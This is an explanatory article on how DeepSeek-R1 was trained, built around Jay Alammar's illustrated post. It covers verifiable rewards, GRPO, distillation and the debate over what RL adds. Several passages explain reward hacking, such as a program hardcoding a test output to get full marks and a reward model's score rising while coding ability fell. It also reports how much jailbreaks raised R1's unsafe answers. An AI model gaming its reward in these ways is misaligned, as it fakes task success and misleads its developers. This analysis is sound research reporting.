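# Jay Alammar's "The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1" and how reasoning models are trained

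## The post, its author and the terms it assumes

*The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1* explains, in words and drawings, how the Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Jay Alammar, an engineer who has explained machine learning to a wide readership for years, published it in his newsletter in January 2025. The post is short and assumes the reader already knows many of its terms.

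A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model does the same, but it may use most of its tokens to work through the problem and only the last few to reply. This working is called the chain of thought, and Alammar calls its tokens "thinking tokens". Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:15. An ordinary model may immediately answer "1 hour 35 minutes". A reasoning model first writes that 9:40 to 10:40 is an hour and that 35 minutes remain, perhaps checks the sum another way, and then answers. Each token takes computation to produce, so a longer chain of thought requires more computation.

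### Alammar and the "Illustrated" posts

Alammar's best-known piece, *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018), explains the Transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's large language models. He says he will "oversimplify things a bit" and introduce the concepts one by one. He first presents the model as a closed box that translates a sentence from one language into another, then opens it to show a stack of encoders and a stack of decoders, and follows single words through it. To explain self-attention, the mechanism by which the network relates words to one another, he takes a sentence about an animal that did not cross the street "because it was too tired" and asks how a program could tell that "it" means the animal and not the street. He then works through the arithmetic in six small steps before giving the compact matrix formula. The post on R1 has much the same structure,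 but it stops before reaching a formula.

*The Illustrated Transformer* has been translated into ten languages and used in courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other universities. One of its readers later translated Alammar's first book into Chinese, and recalls in the *Translator's Preface* (2025) agreeing to the job on seeing Alammar's name.

That book is *Hands-On Large Language Models* (2024), which Alammar wrote with Maarten Grootendorst for programmers who use Python. It contains almost 300 illustrations, according to Grootendorst's page *Books*, and its third chapter is an updated and longer version of the Transformer post. Alammar had announced the project to his subscribers after moving an older mailing list to the newsletter platform Substack, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. The author biographies in the Chinese edition, *图解大模型* (2025), describe Alammar as a director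 and engineering fellow at Cohere, which sells access to language models, and Grootendorst as a clinical data scientist with degrees in psychology who works at a Dutch cancer centre. Some of Alammar's beginners' guides ended up in the documentation of NumPy and pandas, two widely used Python libraries.

In the R1 post, Alammar refers readers who lack the background to the book, and he takes the figures for his recap of ordinary training from its twelfth chapter.

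### The release of R1

DeepSeek (2025) announced the model on 20 January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1 Release* and described its performance as on par with that of o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek published R1 with open weights. Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines or train it further. The MIT licence allows commercial use, and DeepSeek explicitly permitted others to train new models on R1's outputs. It also released six smaller models that it had trained this way.

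The method drew at least as much attention as the weights. OpenAI had shown that a model could benefit from long reasoning but had disclosed few details of o1's training. Nathan Lambert (2025), who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, the day after the release, that research on reasoning models had until then lacked "a clear seminal paper". He also noted that a million tokens of output cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1.

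Alammar gives similar reasons for writing. R1 has open weights and comes with smaller versions, and DeepSeek had shared a training method that others could use to reproduce a model like o1. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but Lambert pointed out that the company had not disclosed the training data, which anyone would need to repeat the training exactly. DeepSeek has since released a revised R1, in May 2025, and a preview of its V4 series, in April 2026, but the post is still useful for the training method it describes.

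### The three-step recipe

Alammar starts with the three steps developers used to make chat models before R1: language modelling, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, traces this sequence to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which described the method behind the first ChatGPT model. The question about the train can serve as an example for all three steps.

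Language modelling comes first. The network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each point gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model, in DeepSeek's case DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model given the question about the train will continue the text in some likely way. It may give the answer, but it may just as well add a second question about a bus, because such questions often appear together in school worksheets and nothing in the training so far has marked a question as something to answer.

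Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, and the model trains on them much as before, by predicting the answer's tokens from the prompt. One pair might be the train question and "1 hour 35 minutes". After enough pairs on enough subjects, the model also answers new questions in the style of the examples.

In preference tuning, the model writes its own answers. It might produce a bare "95" and, on a second try, "1 hour 35 minutes" with a line of working. A person marks the second as better. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train another network, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score, the reward. The chat model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole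 procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

SFT requires someone to supply a good answer, whereas RL requires only a way to score what the model writes. For a conversational or literary request, the score has to come from people or from a network that imitates their taste. For the train question, a few lines of code can check whether the answer equals 95 minutes. Much of what was new in R1 comes from being able to score answers with code.

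Alammar writes that R1 itself still follows the general recipe. It starts from the V3 base model, not the finished V3 chat model, and goes through both SFT and preference tuning. R1 differs in how DeepSeek carried out those later steps.

### How the post is built

Alammar highlights three features of R1's training. The first is the SFT data, 600,000 long examples of reasoning that would have been very expensive to get from human writers. The second is the interim model that generated them, a specialist that was good at reasoning and worse at everything else. The third is the large-scale RL that produced this specialist. In discussing RL, he also describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier experiment in which DeepSeek applied RL to the base model without SFT.

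This order teaches well because each item answers the question raised by the one before. Once readers learn that a model wrote the 600,000 examples, for instance, they will want to know how that model was made. But the order runs roughly backwards in time. DeepSeek made R1-Zero first. It then gathered a few thousand starter examples, some of them from R1-Zero's output, and used these together with RL to make the interim model. The interim model wrote the large set of examples, DeepSeek trained the base model afresh on that set, and a last phase of RL on both reasoning and general requests produced R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company's own paper, follows a more natural order and gives R1-Zero a full section before turning to R1. Alammar calls the interim specialist "an unnamed sibling", but the revised version of the paper labels the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3,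 and the specialist is Dev2.

The post ends with R1's architecture, a stack of 61 Transformer decoder blocks. The first three are dense, meaning that they use all their weights to process every token. The other 58 are mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. So the model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

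Alammar promises the "main intuitions" and leaves out much of the detail. The post has no formula for the RL step and does not name the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), although the reading list at the end includes a video on the paper that introduced it. The smaller distilled models appear only in the opening list of reasons why R1 matters. The text includes hardly any test scores. Alammar also does not discuss the risks of AI or its governance. He mentions a "safety reward model" only once, as one of the scorers in the final phase of RL.

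Most of these gaps do little harm in an introduction, but one could mislead readers. Alammar explains that the interim model was poor at ordinary tasks and that R1 is good at them, yet the only SFT data he describes is the reasoning data. DeepSeek also used about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions. A reader who doesn't know this would have to credit the final RL phase with all of R1's general ability.

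### Who used it, and how it compares

The post was soon translated into Chinese, Korean and Turkish. On 12 February 2025 a Stanford reading group called REFORM held a session on DeepSeek, which Stanford's *REFORM Schedule and Past Meetings* lists under post-training. The slides for it, Wang and Xu's *Deepseek-R1 Explained* (2025), use Alammar's drawings in several places, including where they contrast a normal model with a reasoning model and where they describe R1-Zero. *DeepSeek R1 for beginners*, an English version of a Russian post by the writer of the Telegram channel AbstractDL, uses Alammar's picture of automatic checks on several answers to one coding question to explain GRPO, which Alammar never mentions. The picture suits the purpose because GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

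The material also appeared in print, in an appendix on R1 in the Chinese edition of *Hands-On Large Language Models* (May 2025). There, Alammar and Grootendorst describe the last RL phase in nearly the same words as the post. They then wrote a separate book for Chinese readers, *Illustrated DeepSeek* (图解DeepSeek技术), with almost 120 colour illustrations on reasoning models, mixture-of-experts layers and attention. Their latest book, *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents* (2026), covers systems that plan and act with some independence.

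Two other explanations from the same period cover the same model, and Alammar recommends both. In *A Visual Guide to Reasoning LLMs*, Grootendorst first distinguishes the computation used to train a model from the computation used while it answers, then surveys ways of using the latter. The simplest is to sample many answers and take the most common one. Others use a trained network to score each answer, or each step of the reasoning, and search for the best path. He reaches R1 only after this long introduction and presents it as one method among several. Grootendorst names GRPO, reports the 200,000 general examples, gives a section to distillation and describes two techniques that DeepSeek tried without success.

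Grootendorst and Alammar mean different things by verification, which may confuse someone who reads both guides. Grootendorst writes that "no verifiers were involved" in R1, while Alammar treats automatic verification as central. For Grootendorst, a verifier is typically a language model specially trained to judge answers, and DeepSeek did avoid those when it trained R1-Zero to reason. Alammar means ordinary programs, such as a test suite that runs the model's code.

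Lambert wrote for people who might try to build such a model themselves. He divides the work into four stages, with R1-Zero as a preliminary "step 0", and at each stage notes what DeepSeek had left out: the problems used in training, the exact size of the rewards, and the balance between reasoning and general requests in the final phase. DeepSeek has since filled some of these gaps, and the revised paper has supplements on the training data and the computing set-up. Lambert could also compare the scale with his own team's RL runs, which usually lasted hundreds of steps, while the graphs for R1-Zero showed thousands. He expected most researchers to skip R1-Zero because they could now get their starter examples from R1, whereas Alammar
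treats R1-Zero as the experiment that made the rest of the recipe possible.

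## Training a model to reason with automatically checked answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by running RL on V3-Base. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every question in a batch, a program scored them, and DeepSeek used the scores to update the model's weights. Each question therefore needed something to check an answer against, such as a known result or a set of tests. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

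### Questions that a program can check

Alammar illustrates the idea with a request for Python code that sorts a list of numbers and puts 42 at the start. He imagines four completions. The first is not code, the second is code in another language, the third is Python but fails its tests, and the fourth is correct. He suggests several automatic checks. A linter, a program that inspects code without running it, can check whether the text is valid Python. Running the code shows whether it crashes. Another language model can write unit tests, which compare the program's output with the expected output, and timing the programs could make it possible to favour faster ones.

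DeepSeek's own scoring, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, was simpler and used two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended only on the end result. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and a compiler checked code against prepared test cases. The format reward went to answers that kept the reasoning between two fixed markers, separate from the reply. The prompt required this layout but gave no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to see which methods the model would develop without guidance.

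The difference matters little for picking out the correct answer, since text that is not Python fails the tests anyway. Tests can also check speed. For the coding problems in R1's later starter data, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate very large inputs, so that inefficient solutions would exceed the time limit. It then threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept sets of tests that caught known wrong solutions.

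### From scores to an update

GRPO turns the scores into a training signal by comparing answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose Alammar's four completions form a group, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise. One of the four passes, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

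| Completion | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not code | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Code, but not Python | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Python, but fails the tests | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the other three less likely. Giving all four the format reward as well would not change the advantages, because the mean would rise by as much as each reward. The nearly correct answer in the third row gets the same negative advantage as the answer that was not code. Scoring with partial credit, which Alammar's longer list of checks would allow, could give those two answers different rewards.

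The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces any mistaken steps in a correct answer along with the rest. This does limited damage because, over many answers, useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. In DeepSeek's groups of 16, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87, but when 15 are correct, each of them gets only 0.26. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, because it is too easy or too hard at that point in training.

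PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, calculates advantages using a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. That network has to predict from a partial answer how good the finished answer will be, which is difficult when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of this prediction, which saves much of the memory and computation.

The full GRPO formula also limits changes to the model in two ways. The first, clipping, is needed because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the version that had written them. Clipping uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that wrote it. Once that ratio has risen past a set limit for an answer with a positive advantage, or fallen past one for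 an answer with a negative advantage, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. The second is a small penalty for differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model, which is an earlier copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without limiting how far it could eventually go.

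### The run and its scores

The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. It took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of training the base model.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a US high-school math competition. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With majority voting, which takes the most common of 64 answers to each problem, R1-Zero reached 86.7%, or 26 of the 30. The gains on MATH, an easier collection of competition problems, came mostly from the most difficult level, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The easier levels reached 90% or more early and stayed there. The answers also grew much longer during training.

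The January 2025 version of the paper, which Alammar used, reported 71.0% for single answers on AIME, with the same starting point and the same result for voting. Alammar calls R1-Zero competitive with o1. That is fair for maths, since an early o1 model scored 74.4% on single answers and 83.3% with voting in that version's comparison. It is less accurate for programming, where R1-Zero had a rating of 1,444 on the contest site Codeforces and o1 had 1,843.

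Some of the AIME score could come from memorized answers, since the competition took place in February 2024 and the base model's training data runs to July. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but says paraphrases may remain. The finished R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after it was trained, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the 2024 score.

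### Why DeepSeek kept to rules

Rule-based scoring is reliable only if its tests are thorough. If the sorting question came with a single test, the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returned 42, 1, 2, 3 would get full marks. This is reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn a high score without doing the intended task. DeepSeek expected more reward hacking with neural reward models, because a long RL run gives the model many chances to find answers that the network scores too highly. Retraining the network to fix these errors would also have required more computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek therefore used only rule-based rewards for R1-Zero.

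DeepSeek tried process reward models, networks that score each step of the reasoning. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning, and more trouble deciding whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, human labels were too slow to collect at scale, and using the network still led to reward hacking. The network was useful for ranking finished answers but didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale RL. This is stronger evidence against using a network to judge steps than against rewarding steps at all. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial problems in which a program could check every step, and found that step-level rewards reduced reward hacking and improved the reasoning.

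The other failed attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek split answers into parts, searched through possible continuations using a network that estimated their value, and trained on the resulting answers. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Limiting the number of branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and a good value network was hard to train. The search could improve answers from a finished model, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model itself.

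Relying on rules also limited which questions DeepSeek could use. It left out mathematical proofs because a program can compare two numbers but cannot easily judge an argument in ordinary prose. Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem if the model writes its proof in their language. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, and the result can serve as a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek had already used such feedback in 2024 for a separate specialist model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and in April 2025 it extended the approach to a prover of R1's size. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

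### Why so little labelled data was enough

Alammar says R1-Zero could do without worked solutions because base models had passed a certain threshold of quality and answers to reasoning problems can be checked automatically. The questions still needed labels of a kind, such as the answer key to a competition, but a few digits per problem take far less work to produce than pages of written reasoning.

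DeepSeek's early failures support the first reason. RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-weight model or a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights did improve. Given the advantage formula, one possible cause is that the smaller models produced too few correct answers to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6% of its groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, and if accuracy is the only reward, it learns nothing from the other groups. V3-Base already got 15.6% of its AIME answers right before RL began.

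Even a model with 7 billion weights can benefit from RL if its earlier training has prepared it well. DeepSeek later ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9%. On AIME 2025, the two versions scored 18.1% and 4.6%. A comparison with the base model's own score before RL would show the effect of RL more clearly.

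DeepSeek ran this experiment to address the suspicion that R1-Zero was only reviving reasoning it had absorbed from OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them, though DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. The dates make it unlikely that the reasoning came from o1, because the base model's data ends in July 2024 and OpenAI released o1 in September. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August, so it cannot have learned from o1 either. The dates don't rule out help from step-by-step solutions that earlier OpenAI models had written and that were already on the web, and that help would be part of what made the base model strong enough.

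### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

RL may have taught R1-Zero methods that V3-Base lacked, or it may have made R1-Zero reliable at what V3-Base could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

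Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its tries and another in 2%, and RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 6% to 45%. But over 256 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better on the first try, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. It also assigned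 high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, as one would expect if RL had mostly selected from answers the base model could already produce.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at high k but attribute this to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. The researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary RL, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256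 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Standard GRPO gives no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because the advantages are all zero, so they changed the calculation to penalize wrong answers. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each try will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

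The question is easier to answer when researchers control the base model's training. Zhang and colleagues trained small models (100 million weights) from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. On those problems, RL improved first-try accuracy but did not change pass@128. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. When the problems used unfamiliar settings, RL helped only if about 1% of the pre-training data had included those settings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps had been testing different kinds of task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a literature review, largely agrees.

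New and old abilities may also be harder to tell apart than the dispute implies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes new capabilities to greater reliability in steps the model could already perform. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 200 tries. If RL raises that rate to 99%, the model succeeds about 60% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

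Work from November 2026 has not settled whether RL lets a model solve problems its base model could not. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical RL training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries, and the RL-trained model solved 19, including none of the ten the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer run as a result, though it acknowledges that 30 problems are few and that it did not test recipes designed for prolonged training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that hard problems do most to extend what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget easier ones, which can hide the gain in a total score.

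It is hard to say whether RL only sharpened abilities that R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, already had. V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and Zhang and colleagues found only sharpening in areas that earlier training had covered well. DeepSeek's explanation, that the base model produces plausible candidates and RL picks out the good ones, also suggests sharpening. But most of the evidence for sharpening comes from much smaller models and often from shorter runs. Chen and colleagues, for example, used about a fifth as many answers as DeepSeek. R1-Zero's long run, with its regular changes of reference model, looks more like the prolonged recipes that *What Broke & Why* did not test. The weights of both models are public, and comparing them over several hundred tries per problem would be a more direct test than any of this evidence.

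## Using a reasoning model's answers to train DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but it would have made a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and after thousands of tokens of reasoning it gave only a bare final answer. It was also weak at ordinary requests. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a length limit, it scored 46.6%, while the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1%. R1-Zero's training explains much of this. A program that checks a final number gives the same score whatever language the reasoning is in, and none of the training questions asked for an essay or a translation.

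DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults while keeping the reasoning ability. The process had five steps: SFT, RL, collecting a much larger set of examples, SFT again and RL again.

### A few thousand readable examples

DeepSeek first had R1-Zero answer thousands of reasoning questions several times each. Software kept the answers that were correct and legible, and removed those with repetition or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then translated the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary and used it to write a short solution, which it was instructed not to add new steps to. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model imitated their versions to produce more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek calls the resulting examples cold-start data, and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the base model to produce the first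 intermediate model, Dev1.

Alammar writes that the set "might be 5,000 examples". The number is an illustration, since DeepSeek only says "thousands". He also quotes the January 2025 paper's reason for using the set, to avoid an unstable start to RL. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* says the set was mainly meant to make the product more pleasant to use. The two reasons are compatible, but the second better explains why DeepSeek spent so much effort on style.

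Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, against R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the starter set. But Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, and V3-Base solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before any RL. Training on a few thousand good examples therefore closed most of the gap to R1-Zero's score.

### The interim reasoning model

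DeepSeek next ran RL on Dev1, with the same rule-based rewards as before and one addition, a reward for language consistency:

language reward = words of the chain of thought in the target language ÷ all words of the chain of thought

If 900 of the 1,000 words in a chain of thought are in the target language, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this to the other rewards. A correct answer gets 1 for accuracy and a wrong one gets 0, so a wrong answer written entirely in the target language can't score higher than a correct answer written in another language. The language reward has the most influence when all the answers in a group are correct, because their accuracy rewards are equal and cancel out. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in language can then produce advantages of normal size.

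To test the reward, DeepSeek ran RL with and without it on a model with 7 billion weights. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores for the sake of readability.

This stage produced Dev2, the interim reasoning model, whose strong reasoning came in a form that suited further training. Its scores mostly fit Alammar's description of a specialist. Dev2 had a Codeforces rating of 1,687, well above R1-Zero's 1,444, but it trailed the ordinary V3 chat model in conversation and instruction following. The exception was maths, where R1-Zero still led by 77.9% to 74.0% on AIME and by 88.1% to 73.9% on a Chinese olympiad.

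### The 800,000 examples

Alammar says DeepSeek needed RL, even though it already had examples to train on, because it needed far more of them. People can put together 5,000 long examples, but R1 needed 600,000, and the interim model could write them.

DeepSeek gave Dev2 a large collection of questions, sampled several answers to each and kept only the correct ones, which is called rejection sampling. Rules could not check every answer, so for some questions DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Rejection sampling can produce a training set that is more accurate than the model's usual output. If Dev2 solves a problem in four tries out of 16, the next model is trained only on the four correct answers.

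The other 200,000 or so examples included writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used for V3 and added software tasks such as program repair and web design. For some requests, it had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, but not for simple ones such as "hello". These examples were much shorter than the reasoning ones. By DeepSeek's counts, general subjects made up about 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens.

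DeepSeek estimates that the computation for its SFT data cost $10,000, or little more than one cent per example. This estimate excludes the wages of the annotators who checked part of the data.

DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and trained it on the whole set for two or three passes, producing Dev3.

### The last RL stage

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps and mixed reasoning questions with general requests. DeepSeek used rules to score answers to the reasoning questions, as before. For the general requests, it used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

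DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, chose the better answer in each pair used to train the helpfulness reward model. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and kept the lengths of winners and losers similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers. This left 66,000 pairs. The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final reply, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the chain of thought as well.

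Here DeepSeek observed the reward hacking it had feared from neural reward models. When it trained with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. This limits reward hacking but doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit. DeepSeek still regards RL on tasks such as writing as an open problem.

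The table shows the results at each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language-model judge picks the tested model's answer over a reference answer, and adjusts for answer length.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
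| Dev2 | RL on Dev1 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on Dev3 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

After all five steps, R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. Most of the work went into recovering R1-Zero's ability in maths in a model that people could use. Programming improved more, and the last stage added 283 points to the Codeforces rating, although DeepSeek calls that stage's effect on code and maths marginal.

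Alammar leaves out the general examples, but this matters little for conversation. On AlpacaEval, the second round of SFT added only 6.3 points, while the final RL added 25.5. The SFT data mattered more for practical programming, where that round raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, from 25.6% to 44.8%.

The jump on AlpacaEval may overstate the improvement. A language model judged the test and another had supplied the preferences used in training, so R1 could have learned to produce answers that such judges rate highly. Human votes offer a partial check. A few days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that uses people's votes on anonymous answers and corrects for length and formatting.

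### Safety scores and cost

Even with the safety reward, R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6%. The two models share a base, so the difference comes from their later training, but the test can't show which step caused it.

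These figures are for the models alone. DeepSeek's online service also checks users' messages against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. With this filter, R1's unsafe rate fell to 8.5%, but its refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. The filter matters most against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate to 85.9% for unfiltered R1 and 36.4% for unfiltered V3. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers to add their own.

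DeepSeek estimates that the whole process cost $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for training R1 itself and $10,000 for the SFT data. The total uses the same assumptions as the R1-Zero figure and excludes the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller model.

### Distilling smaller models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models that other companies had already released. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek used SFT, with no RL afterwards. Training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation.

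DeepSeek describes the six smaller models as distilled from R1, and says in one appendix that R1 generated the examples. But according to its detailed account of the data, the reasoning examples came from the interim model, before R1 existed, and much of the rest came from V3. The name "R1-Distill" is therefore slightly imprecise.

Distillation suits small models because it gives them far more information per answer than RL does. In RL, a model writes thousands of tokens and receives one score, and it learns little from problems it never solves. In SFT, every token of the teacher's answer is a target, and the examples averaged more than 5,000 tokens. A student can learn from full solutions to problems it could not have solved itself.

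DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, code and science questions, and the other learned only from the examples.

| Test | RL alone | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

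Distillation did better than RL on every test and needed much less computation, not counting what was used to train the teacher. RL may still be useful for small models. DeepSeek expected that adding it after distillation would improve them substantially, but left that work to others. It also pointed out that distillation alone cannot advance the state of the art, which may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

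Ability transferred unevenly to the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights. It solved 28.9% of AIME problems, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning before answering. But GPT-4o did much better on LiveCodeBench (32.9% to 16.9%) and on GPQA Diamond (49.9% to 33.8%), a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. This is probably because competition maths depends mainly on method, whereas science questions also require facts that a very small network has little room to store. The programming results fit this explanation less well, because the small model trailed on LiveCodeBench but had the higher Codeforces rating, 954 to 759.

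### Open reproductions and newer methods

R1's release included the weights but not the 800,000 examples. Alammar's reading list includes Open R1, a Hugging Face project to reproduce the model openly. In 2025 the project published 350,000 reasoning examples written by R1 and used them to train a model with 7 billion weights, which roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

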